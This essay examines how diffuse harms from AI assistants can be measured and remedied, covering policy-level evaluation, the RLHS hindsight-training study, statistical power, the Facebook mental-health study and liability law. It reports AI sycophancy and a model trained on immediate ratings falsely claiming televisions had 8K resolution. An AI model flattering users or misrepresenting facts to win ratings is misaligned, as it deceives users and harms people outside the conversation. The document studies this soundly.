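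Collecting reports without combining them achieves less. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from studying them as a whole.

Another of their examples, Fairfare, does not depend on anyone noticing a harm. It is a tool that gathers earnings data from drivers who work through ride-hailing apps. Drivers can contribute without feeling underpaid, and the combined data can still show that they are underpaid. Statistics from the project have influenced legislation. Something similar for AI would be closer to a population survey than to a reporting system. It would collect ordinary facts from people, such as how often they see their families, whether or not they had a complaint.

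### Judging whole conversations

Another reply is to show the judge more than one answer. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each response would pass a standard safety test, but the companion gradually shapes the student's decisions and emotional attachments. They argue that researchers should study exchanges over many turns and sessions, and measure the effects on the person as well as what the model writes.

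Researchers can study these harms in three ways. Logs of real conversations are plentiful and realistic, but they are private and seldom show what caused what. Controlled studies with volunteers can establish causes, but they are expensive and artificial. Simulated users are cheap and can be put through conversations that would be unethical to try on a teenager, but they tend to oversimplify marginalised groups and have no real family or friends whom the conversations could affect.

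Longer evaluations don't require users to complain, because researchers can measure dependence or loneliness directly. They are well suited to harms that build up in one person from imperceptibly small contributions, like the pain of Parfit's torture victims. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and suggests studying user-level patterns.

But someone who reviews one person's six months of conversation is still judging a single case. Someone who read a novelist's entire history with an assistant might see only a writer who was steadily improving, and would not learn whether other novels were becoming more alike. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly concede that controlled evaluations may measure effects on individuals and still miss wider patterns in institutions and social life.

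Their most useful suggestion for diffuse harms may be to return to judging single answers. Once experiments on people have linked a model's behaviour to a measurable effect, developers can easily test for that behaviour one answer at a time. This amounts to subtracting three sacks from every recommendation of red potatoes. The judge still sees one answer, but someone else has already worked out how much harm answers of that kind do.

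### Giving the judge figures for the whole population

A developer could also tell each judge what everyone else is doing. A rater who knew that one more field of red potatoes would make the district lose three sacks would reject the red potato without any farmer having to complain. But the rater would be relying on whoever measured the blight, and could not have discovered that loss by studying the answer.

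Population figures are less helpful when the harm has a threshold. Suppose instead that blight breaks out only if more than 500 fields are red, and every farm then loses five sacks. If 400 fields are red, a judge can correctly approve one more. But if the other 600 farmers each ask a different judge in the same week, and all the judges receive the same figure, the judges will approve 600 more red fields and cause an outbreak. Each farm will then harvest 96 sacks instead of the 100 it would have harvested if everyone had planted white.

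To avoid this, each judge would need to know what the other judges were going to decide. The best result, 100,500 sacks, requires exactly 500 red fields and 500 white ones. Judging each answer separately can't produce that split, because two farmers with identical land who ask the same question have to receive different advice.

### Judging the policy

A judge who scores policies compares their total results over all the cases they cover. In the threshold example, the judge would compare 100,000 sacks if everyone plants white, 96,000 if everyone plants red, and 100,500 if the assistant recommends each to half the farmers. The judge can make this comparison even if nobody has noticed a harm and no single recommendation did any damage.

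A policy score has to be more than an average of verdicts on single answers. If the 1,000 raters in the first example averaged their opinions, the policy of always recommending red potatoes would get a perfect score.

For a real assistant, a judge can look at many answers together. Suppose researchers collect 100 quarrels between a brother and a sister and ask the assistant about each one twice, once from each sibling's point of view. If the assistant tells both siblings that they are right in 80 of the quarrels, something is wrong with its general tendency, even if each reply seems kind and sensible and nobody can say which ones were mistaken. Cheng and colleagues detected sycophancy in a related way, by comparing how often models and humans endorsed people's behaviour. The expert testers who found GPT-4o slightly off may have been making this sort of judgment informally.

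Appointed representatives are probably more useful for judging an assistant's general policies than for judging single answers. A panel of citizens who read answers one by one would be another group of raters. But a developer could ask the panel whether an assistant should generally take the user's side in a family dispute, and its members could consider the relatives who aren't part of the conversation. Dai and colleagues point out that most research on giving the public a say in AI concerns a model's development, and argue that people should also be able to object once the model is in use.

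Someone who judges a whole policy can still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B test compared two policies by giving one group of people the old model and another the new one, but it went wrong because OpenAI counted what users liked. The same test could detect very small effects on other measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each. A difference of 0.01 standard deviations requires about 160,000 people per group, which is more than most university laboratories can recruit but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

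Those measures would also have to cover people outside the conversation. Counting one-sided replies can show that an assistant favours its users, but not how many sisters didn't get a phone call as a result.

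## Waiting for the outcome before judging

A developer could find out about the missing phone calls by waiting a few months and then asking people how often they speak to their families. The strongest version of this approach for AI models is Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a training method that Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *RLHS* on shopping advice and two similar tasks.

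### Why immediate ratings reward rosy predictions

People usually rate advice as soon as they have read it. Someone who asks which television to buy can't yet know whether the recommended one will suit them, so their rating depends on a prediction based largely on what the assistant has just told them. An assistant can therefore earn a high rating by recommending a suitable television or by making an unsuitable one sound suitable, and training on those ratings reinforces both.

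In one example, a customer needs an 8K television, but none of the three on sale has that resolution. A model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while a model trained with hindsight answered that none did.

### How hindsight simulation works

Making real people live with bad advice in order to collect their ratings would be slow and often unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. The training has five steps:

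1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about three products.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" works out what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator who knows the outcome compares this assistant's service with another's and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of advice more likely.

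The world model's input doesn't include the conversation, so describing a product more attractively can't improve the simulated outcome. The world model may still make mistakes, but they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so they don't cause training to favour lies.

The other two tasks were recommending restaurants and choosing online courses. In all three, each option had a price and eight other features, listed in a table visible to the assistant but not to the customer. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the outcomes and acted as evaluator.

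Liang and colleagues used a score they call true utility to measure how well a customer really did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

In the shopping task, training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings produced almost perfect satisfaction (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1) but a true utility of −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, although its simulations were less accurate.

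The researchers then recruited 200 people to play customers in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a model trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the model after making their decision, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
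| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two models apart before they knew the outcome, but the difference was obvious afterwards. This is good evidence that hindsight helps when a single fact settles whether the advice was good, but weaker evidence for advice on careers or marriages. The participants also didn't spend their own money on the televisions. The researchers compared the AI evaluator with people in ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority every time. That is a small test, since an evaluator that disagreed with people a quarter of the time would still match them in all ten about once in 18 attempts.

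Hindsight corrects only the harms that show up in the outcome the evaluator sees, so it can miss diffuse ones. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two had them, at $950 and $770. A model trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 one qualified. The customer bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain. In this version of the training, the evaluator learned only about the product the customer bought, so it could not tell that the customer had wasted $180. Liang and colleagues also tried a version in which the evaluator sees every product, which should prevent this.

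### Whose outcomes count

The method defines a user's utility as

U = Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here k is the moment when the conversation ends and N is the number of later steps the evaluator sees. At each step, sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the user's action, and r is how good that state and action are for a user with preferences θ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less.

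Every term in this sum belongs to one user. Suppose a flattering answer benefits the brother by 3 units and harms his sister by 5. U is 3, so training favours the answer. The sister's loss can enter the sum only through θ, if her brother cares about it. If he later misses her, he might rate the advice poorly in hindsight, which is an improvement on a thumbs-up on the day, but if he doesn't miss her, he will still be satisfied.

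Liang and colleagues did not design the method for effects on other people, let alone whole populations, so this is a limit on its use and not a mistake. Their general definition allows the "human" to be a group or an institution, but all their experiments score single users.

Waiting longer doesn't bring anyone else into the sum. The researchers prove that a comparison between two assistants gets closer to the truth as N grows, with an error of at most

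γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the error is at most 3.1 units after ten steps and 0.05 after 50. But waiting the extra 40 steps takes up more of the same person's life. Discounting also gives slow harms little weight. With the same γ, a loss that arrives 50 steps later counts for about half a percent of its size.

A developer could extend the method by adding up the utilities of everybody in the population, users or not. The flattering answer would then score 3 − 5 = −2, and training would discourage it. But the world model would have to predict how a sympathetic reply to one man affects his sister's year. In the shop, it could check a table to see whether a television had 8K resolution, but there is no such table for effects on the sister. The developer could build in the assumption that flattery lowers a relative's utility by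 5 units, but the simulation would then just repeat that assumption.

The problem remains even if the world model's mistakes are independent of what the assistant says. A world model that always leaves the sister out gives the assistant no reason to consider her, though it also gives no reason to deceive her brother. Somebody has to observe what happens to real people before a simulation can include it.

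### How many people it takes to see a small harm

Researchers need to compare a group whose assistant flatters with a group whose assistant doesn't, because observing one brother can't show what he would have done after different advice. The smaller the harm, the larger both groups must be.

Suppose that without flattery 1% of people fall out permanently with a close relative each year. Call this rate p. If each group has n people, chance alone makes the difference between the two groups' rates vary, with a standard error of

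√(2p(1 − p)/n)

By convention, researchers treat a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, they need a true difference, d, that is another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d² ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the same rule this way. The exact multiplier is 15.7, and *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* (Lehr, 1992) suggests that researchers memorise 16.

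| Rise in the yearly rate | People needed in each group | Extra cases in the flattered group | Extra cases among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points (1% to 1.1%) | about 158,000 | 158 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 percentage points (1% to 1.01%) | about 16 million | 1,584 | 10,000 |

Lehr takes p as the average of the two groups' rates, which raises the first figure to about 166,000 and hardly changes the second. Detecting a harm one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. The experiment itself then harms more people, because the group grows faster than the risk shrinks. Finding the larger effect would end about 158 relationships, and finding the smaller one would end ten times as many. Both numbers are well below what the full population would lose, but they would be difficult to explain to an ethics committee.

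The comparison tests the policy of flattering people rather than any single reply, because no reply has a comparison group of its own.

A result that shows no significant difference can also be misleading. An experiment with two groups of a million people each is large enough to detect a rise of about 0.04 percentage points, which in a country with 50 million users is 20,000 broken relationships a year. If the true figure were 10,000, the experiment would fail to detect it about 70% of the time. A company could then truthfully report that a study of two million people had found no significant harm.

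Researchers also have to choose what to measure. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and none of them has been affected, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. They can require stronger evidence for each outcome, but that takes larger groups, and they may still leave out the outcome that matters.

### Other ways to lose the comparison

The calculation assumes that the comparison group escapes the harm. If flattery spreads through conversation and non-users suffer half as much as users, the difference between the groups is half the true effect. As Lehr points out, detecting half the difference takes four times as many people. If non-users suffer 90% as much, it takes a hundred times as many. If everyone suffers equally, perhaps because a whole society apologises less, comparing the groups won't reveal the harm, however many people are studied.

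Comparing whole towns keeps most of the spillover inside the group that causes it, but each person then provides less information. People in the same town share employers, schools and local news, so their outcomes tend to be similar. This raises the required number of people by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people studied in each town and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same town. With 10,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.001, the factor is about 11. Each group then needs 1.7 million people instead of 158,000, or about 174 towns.

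As adoption approaches 100%, the comparison group becomes smaller and less typical. The last people without an AI assistant may be very old, very poor or firmly opposed to the technology, and their families probably already differed from other families. In a country of 100 million, even 1% of the population is a million people, which is enough for the formula, but their outcomes no longer show how everyone else would have fared without an assistant.

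Comparing the same people before and after the assistant arrived avoids that problem, but other things also change over that time. Suppose broken relationships rise from 1% to 1.1% in the year after a launch. In the same year, rents may have gone up, an election may have divided families, and a rival company may have released its own assistant. Any of these could have caused the increase.

Some damage is also permanent by the time it appears. If an assistant with 100 million users breaks up 10,000 families a year and researchers need five years to notice, 50,000 families will have broken up by then. The company can then change the model, and some of those families may reconcile, but they can't get back the time they lost. Waiting for the outcome works best when a small part of the population tries the model before its general release. It is much less useful when the model is released to everyone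 without such a trial.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Researchers have nevertheless measured at least one plausible diffuse harm years after it happened, without having planned an experiment. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges one after another until September 2006, when it opened to the public. Limited servers were one reason for the slow pace. During the college rollout, only students with an email address from a college that had joined could sign up.

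Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges to estimate its effect on students. They took most of the dates from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed newly added colleges. The organisation that ran a long-running student health survey then matched the dates to its records and removed the colleges' names. The survey had asked the same questions about depression, anxiety and other conditions since 2000, and by 2008 it had more than 430,000 responses.

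The method is called difference-in-differences. In the Tech Policy Press interview *A Causal Link Between Facebook and Mental Health*, Makarin explained that the researchers compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that had not. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of depressed students rises from 25% to 30% at a college that gets Facebook and from 22% to 25% at one that doesn't. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 5 − 3 = 2 percentage points. The first college's higher starting rate doesn't affect the estimate, because the method compares only the changes.

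The estimate is right only if mental health at both colleges would have followed parallel trends without Facebook. This isn't obvious, because Facebook went first to more selective colleges, where students already had worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends before the site arrived. They also compared students at the same college who took the survey at the same time but had started college in different years. In early 2006, a Harvard first-year had spent one full semester with Facebook and a final-year student more than three. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health, and this comparison doesn't require different colleges to follow parallel trends.

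Facebook's arrival worsened the researchers' overall index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. They calculate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%, and to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The students they predicted were most prone to mental illness suffered most, and also became more likely to take antidepressants or see a therapist. Students who lived off campus, and could more easily feel left out of what they saw online, also suffered more.

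Studying whole colleges largely accounted for spillovers. The survey never asked who used Facebook, so the estimate includes students who stayed off the site and suffered because their friends were on it, but it doesn't show how much of the harm fell on them. About 85% of students had accounts. If only the rest had suffered, their mental health would have had to fall by 0.57 standard deviations, which is implausible, so most of the harm probably fell on users.

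Experiments that pay people to leave a social network for a few weeks measure only the effect of a short break, during which their friends stay on it. Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) discusses a working paper on an experiment that recruited 19,857 Facebook users, and argues that it offers little evidence of harm. Even if a short break makes little difference, a whole community's adoption of the network could still do harm. But Braghieri and colleagues found an effect on severe depression of 0.07 standard deviations, close to the 0.09 in an earlier experiment with short breaks, so studies of adoption and of short breaks can produce similar results.

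A change that affected every college equally, such as a weak economy, could not explain the result. Any other cause would have had to reach the same colleges in roughly the same order.

By the end of 2005, though, nearly all colleges had Facebook and few were left for comparison, so the most reliable methods could follow its effect for only two survey rounds after it arrived. Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the increase in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. This assumes that its effect stayed the same over the years and did not build up in individual students, but their own finding about longer exposure casts doubt on the second assumption. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on a statistics blog, points out that the site they studied was also a simpler product, with no feed of content and no general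 photo sharing.

The study appeared 18 years after Facebook's launch, when more than half the world's population had a social media account. It came far too late to influence the original decision, but it shows that a harm spread thinly over a population can be detected in hindsight. The study was possible because Facebook had spread slowly and because somebody had been asking students the same questions since before the site existed. AI companies often release a new model to everyone at once. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users reached them within two days, which left no time for such a comparison.

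### Keeping a group back on purpose

A company can deliberately create the kind of comparison that Facebook created by accident. In a long-running holdout, it withholds a change from a small random share of users for months or years while everyone else gets it. Because those users are chosen at random, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, so the company doesn't have to assume parallel trends.

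The holdout group can be fairly small. When the exposed group is very large, it adds almost no random error, so the multiplier in the formula falls from 16 to 8. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% then takes a holdout of about 79,000 people, less than 0.1% of 100 million users. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.01% takes about 8 million.

A holdout measures the effect accurately only if people stay in their groups. If 30% of those held back switch to a rival assistant that flatters just as much, the measured effect shrinks to 70% of the real one, and the holdout has to be about twice as large to detect it. The people who drop out of the study must also be similar in both groups. If people who quarrel with their families are more likely to abandon the flattering assistant, a survey of its remaining users will make it look harmless.

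The company also has to measure outcomes outside its own product. It can use its logs to see how often people return, but it needs surveys or public records to find broken relationships. If it assigns users to groups individually, their relatives and friends will be scattered across both groups, which makes spillovers hard to see. Assigning whole towns instead would help, but the study would need many more people.

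A holdout for one change usually keeps everything else the same, so it measures the effect of that change and not of AI assistants in general. To measure the effect of assistants in general, some people would have to go without one for years. Few would agree, and those who did would be unusual. A company also has little commercial reason to keep a better product from paying customers unless a rule requires it.

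### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

If a harm takes years to appear, even a perfect holdout takes years to detect it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to shorten the wait by combining several early outcomes into a prediction of a late one. Researchers use older records that contain both the early and late outcomes to learn how the early ones predict the late one. Then they calculate the prediction for everyone in a new experiment and compare the average prediction in the treatment and control groups.

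In a job training experiment in California, Athey and colleagues showed that employment in the first six quarters could have been used in place of employment over nine years. Using the earlier data also made the standard errors 35% smaller, as much as making the study about 2.4 times as large would have.

The saving can be much greater for rare harms. Suppose older records show that 1% of people who see their family every month fall out with them within five years, compared with 3% of people who see them less often. Six months into an experiment, 90% of the comparison group see their family monthly but only 88% of the flattered group do. The predicted rates are

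comparison group: 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 3% = 1.20%

flattered group: 0.88 × 1% + 0.12 × 3% = 1.24%

Detecting the drop from 90% to 88% takes six months and fewer than 4,000 people per group. Directly detecting a 0.04-point difference in broken relationships would take five years and about 1.2 million people per group.

This large saving depends on an assumption, stated by Athey and colleagues, that the late outcome does not depend on the treatment once the early outcomes are known. In the example, flattery must affect families only by changing how often they meet. If it also makes people harder to live with but they still visit every month, the prediction is too low. The assumption also failed for the heart drugs in the CAST trial. Using several early outcomes makes it less likely that an effect is missed but can't rule it out.

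The old relationship must also hold in the new situation. In the past, people who rarely saw their families may have stayed away because they already disliked them. If an assistant only makes an affectionate brother a little lazier about visiting, his risk may hardly change, and the prediction would be too high. No older records cover people who grew up with AI assistants, so the first predictions would rest on data from people who lived rather differently. A long-running holdout could test those predictions later, and each completed holdout would make the next prediction more trustworthy.

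### From a total to a person or an answer

Waiting for the outcome can reveal the total harm. Researchers who keep a comparison group and measure the right outcome can learn that a population lost 10,000 relationships a year because of a policy, even if no one has complained. That total is enough to choose between two policies, which is often the decision a developer faces.

Knowing the total harm does not show who the victims are. In the Facebook study, about 27 in every 100 students had depression after the site arrived, when 25 would have had it otherwise. Waiting another 20 years would not show whose depression was due to Facebook, or which photograph or party invitation was responsible. Hindsight works well for harms that can be traced, such as buying the wrong television, because the buyer finds out when it arrives.

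A developer can use a total to improve single answers only indirectly, by learning from it which features to penalise. Researchers would have to test those features one at a time, and each test needs its own group of users. A company with 100 million users could run about 300 separate comparisons at once to detect rises of 0.1 percentage points, but only three to detect rises of 0.01 points.

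## Remedies that do not need a named victim

Harm known only as a total, without names, is hard to bring to court, because judges normally decide whether one particular person or company harmed another. There are still remedies for harms whose victims or culprits nobody can name, and they differ mainly in how much someone has to find out before using them.

| What somebody must know | Remedies |
|---|---|
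| The source, or the possible sources and their shares | Market-share liability, liability in proportion to risk, payment for a lost chance |
| The amount of exposure, in units that can be counted | Taxes, caps, limits on prescribing |
| Only the total harm, or a good reason to expect one | Duties to assess risk, public monitoring, tests of a whole policy |

### Dividing the bill among possible culprits

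Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriages. According to Sindell's lawsuit, the drug gave her a malignant bladder tumour and abnormal growths that doctors had to keep checking for cancer. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and by the time Sindell fell ill, nobody could find out which company had made her mother's pills.

California's courts had already decided a simpler case of this kind. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one of them hit a man in the eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his. Neither could, so it held both liable for the whole injury. But Sindell had sued only a few of the 200 companies, so the maker of her mother's pills might not have been in court.

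The solution in the California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) was to measure each company's likely responsibility by its sales. If a woman sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken, each of them pays that share of her damages unless it can show that it didn't make the pills. With invented figures, and damages of $1 million per woman, the bill looks like this:

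| Company | Share of sales | Pays one woman | Pays 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $400,000 | $400 million |
| B | 25% | $250,000 | $250 million |
| C | 15% | $150,000 | $150 million |
| D | 10% | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Others, not sued | 10% | – | – |

Justice Richardson dissented, partly because a company might have to pay although it probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's illness. In the example, this is true even of A, which had only a 40% chance of having made the pills that injured a given plaintiff. But if 1,000 women sue, A's pills probably injured about 400 of them, and A pays the equivalent of 400 full judgments. Its total payment is therefore about right, even though the amount it pays in each case is wrong.

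In 1985 the California Supreme Court ruled that a company with 10% of national sales did not have a substantial share. In 1988 it limited each company's liability to its own share, so the woman in the example would get $900,000 and bear the rest of the loss herself. In 1989 New York's highest court went further and made companies pay damages in proportion to their share of the national market, even if they could prove that the mother had not taken their pills. This rule bases liability on the risk a company created rather than on whom it hurt.

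Market-share liability can help when nobody knows which manufacturer caused a harm, but it still needs a victim. Sindell couldn't name the manufacturer, but she could identify her illness and the drug she blamed for it. The method also works best when the products are identical. Courts have mostly refused to apply it to asbestos, since some asbestos products are much more dangerous than others. AI assistants also differ, and if one flatters its users twice as often as another, the two may do unequal harm even with the same number of users.

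### Paying for a share of the risk

When the source is known but nobody can tell which patients it harmed, a court could make the defendant pay for the total and divide the money among everyone who might be a victim. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed this for mass injury cases in the 1980s. In the earlier example, 110 of the 10,000 people who took a medicine fell ill when 100 would have done so anyway. If each illness is worth $1 million in damages and the medicine protected nobody, the company did $10 million of harm. The possible rules give very different bills:

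| Rule | People paid | Each receives | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk must have doubled | 0 | – | $0 |
| Every patient gets full damages | 110 | $1 million | $110 million |
| Every patient gets a share in proportion to the risk | 110 | about $91,000 | $10 million |
| Everyone exposed is paid for their lost chance of staying well | 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 million |

Only the last two rules make the company pay for the harm it did. Under the third, 100 people receive money for an illness they would have had anyway, while the ten real victims get only a small part of what they lost. This seems tolerable if the alternative is that nobody gets anything.

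The $10 million is a net figure, so the bill would be the same if the medicine harmed 60 people and protected 50, although there would be six times as many victims. Netting makes sense when a regulator decides whether to allow the medicine, but it is harder to defend as a rule for compensation, because saving one patient doesn't give a surgeon the right to injure another through carelessness.

A scheme that British nuclear employers and trade unions agreed in the 1980s comes close to the third rule. A worker with cancer receives full compensation if the probability that radiation at work caused it is at least 50%. If the probability is between 20% and 50%, the worker receives a quarter, half or three quarters of the full amount. American courts have been reluctant to do anything similar unless a law requires it.

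The rule might suit some AI models well. Suppose a broker's chatbot steers 3,000 customers into the firm's most expensive fund, when an honest one would have recommended it to 2,400. Because the chatbot's replies vary at random, rerunning the conversations would not identify the 600 who were misled. If each of them lost $500, the firm would owe $300,000 under the rule, or $100 to each of the 3,000 customers.

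Some courts already award damages for a lost chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), doctors were slow to diagnose a man's lung cancer, and his chance of surviving for five years fell from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died in either case, so under the usual rule his family would have received nothing. The Washington Supreme Court let the claim go ahead, and several of its judges treated the loss of 14 percentage points as the injury. If the death were valued at $1 million, damages on that basis would be $140,000. Britain's highest court rejected a similar claim in 2005. Courts that accept such claims have mostly limited them to medical negligence cases in which the patient has already got worse, so they would have to extend the rule considerably to compensate 10,000 people who feel well.

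### Who may sue at all

People who feel well face another obstacle in American federal courts. In 2011 a car salesman in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because Ramirez's credit report marked him as a possible terrorist. TransUnion, which produced the report, had checked only whether his first and last names matched a name on a government list. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. An appeals court cut the award to about $40 million.

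The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of these people to other businesses, and the majority held that only they had suffered the "concrete harm" needed for standing, the right to bring a case. The other 6,332 had false alerts in files that no outside business saw during the period in question. The majority held that the risk of somebody seeing the alerts later was not enough for damages, but accepted that an imminent and substantial risk can justify an order to stop the conduct.

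The 9,890 people who took the medicine and stayed well are in much the same position as the 6,332. Paying everyone for a lost chance would spread the money most fairly over the people who bore the risk, but this ruling largely keeps such claims out of federal court, though state courts can set their own rules on standing. The sister whose brother didn't call has a different problem, since she may have suffered a real loss but doesn't know there is anyone to sue.

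### Suing as a group

A class action lets one lawsuit settle the claims of everyone in a similar position. It is the obvious answer to what Smuha calls the threshold problem. No driver will go to court over €7 a year in petrol, but ten million drivers together lose €70 million a year.

AI makes such lawsuits easier when thousands of landlords let the same program set their rents, because a judge can examine one program instead of thousands of decisions. But replacing a printed leaflet with a chatbot that tells every customer something different can make them harder, because the customers may no longer have enough in common to sue together. This difficulty will often be greatest for the harms that are hardest to trace, because a personal assistant tailors its answers to each user.

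Legislators can reduce the difficulty by attaching liability to something that is the same for everyone, such as how a developer trained its model. They can also make using a system an offence whatever its result. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant argued that a video interview scored by AI amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts forbids employers to require. On that theory, every applicant who took the interview has a claim, whether or not they would otherwise have got the job. But a company might then owe money to a million people when its system harmed a few hundred. In federal court, the TransUnion ruling might also prevent applicants from suing if they can show no harm beyond the interview itself.

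A group can have a grievance that none of its members has individually. Suppose a company unlawfully trains a language model on 100,000 little-known novels. The model would earn just as much if any one novel were left out, so no novelist can show that the company profited from their book. The company could use this no-difference argument against each novelist, even though the model would not be good enough to sell without the 100,000 novels as a group. American law has no general doctrine that lets a class win when no member could win alone, so judges or legislators would have to create one. They might start with claims for unjust enrichment, where the remedy depends on what the defendant gained and no one has to measure what each novelist lost.

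### Easier proof in Europe

The European Union has concentrated on making proof easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that a recent correction moved this date forward by one day.

Member states have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were slow to do so. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so by June. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. Five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

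The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) sets out what remains: the person must have suffered damage, the product must have been defective, and the defect must have caused the damage. The Directive helps with the last two in several ways:

- If the claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
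- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that it did.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. These rules could make a large difference for hidden harms. If a medical chatbot talked someone out of seeing a doctor, that person could obtain the records of how the company had tested the chatbot.

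They do much less for diffuse harms. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) points out that only human beings can claim. Claimants must also have suffered a listed kind of damage, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of property or personal data. The list doesn't include a missing phone call or a narrower range of stories. Depression is on the list, but suppose an assistant raises the rate of depression among its users from 25% to 27%, as Facebook's arrival may have done among American students. On the simplest assumptions, the chance that the assistant caused a given user's depression is 2/27, or about 7%, which would be hard to call likely.

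A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt specifically with harm from AI. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) describes its withdrawal in 2025 as part of a general shift from compensation after harm occurs to rules that companies must follow beforehand. Britain is moving in the same direction as the Product Liability Directive, but later. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software as a product.

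### Taxes, caps and prescriptions

A tax can deal with a diffuse harm without any victim coming forward. In the potato example, each red field gave its farmer about one extra sack and lost the district three. A tax of three sacks on every red field would make all 1,000 farmers plant white. Officials would have to measure the loss each red field causes and count the red fields, but they would not have to trace any farmer's blight to its source.

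Carbon taxes and similar schemes show that this can work on a large scale. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes and found that at least 17 had substantially reduced emissions. The clear reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or from 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Most of the prices were lower than many estimates of the damage a tonne of emissions does.

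A cap works better for a harm with a threshold. If blight breaks out only when more than 500 fields are red, the district can sell 500 permits. The farmers then don't need to guess what their neighbours are planting, which was the problem the separate judges couldn't solve. In 1990, the US Congress similarly capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and let their owners trade allowances. Emissions fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010. Cheaper low-sulphur coal and other regulations caused part of the fall, but measuring devices in the chimneys meant there was little dispute about how much each station had emitted.

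Antibiotics have no unit as good as a ton of sulphur dioxide, but health services have managed with a rough one, the number of prescriptions. Hallsworth and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment with 1,581 English general practices that prescribed more antibiotics than most of their neighbours. England's chief medical officer wrote to doctors in half of the practices to tell them so. Over the next six months, those practices issued 3.3% fewer antibiotic prescriptions than the other half, a reduction of about 73,000, without any doctor having to admit that a particular prescription had harmed anyone.

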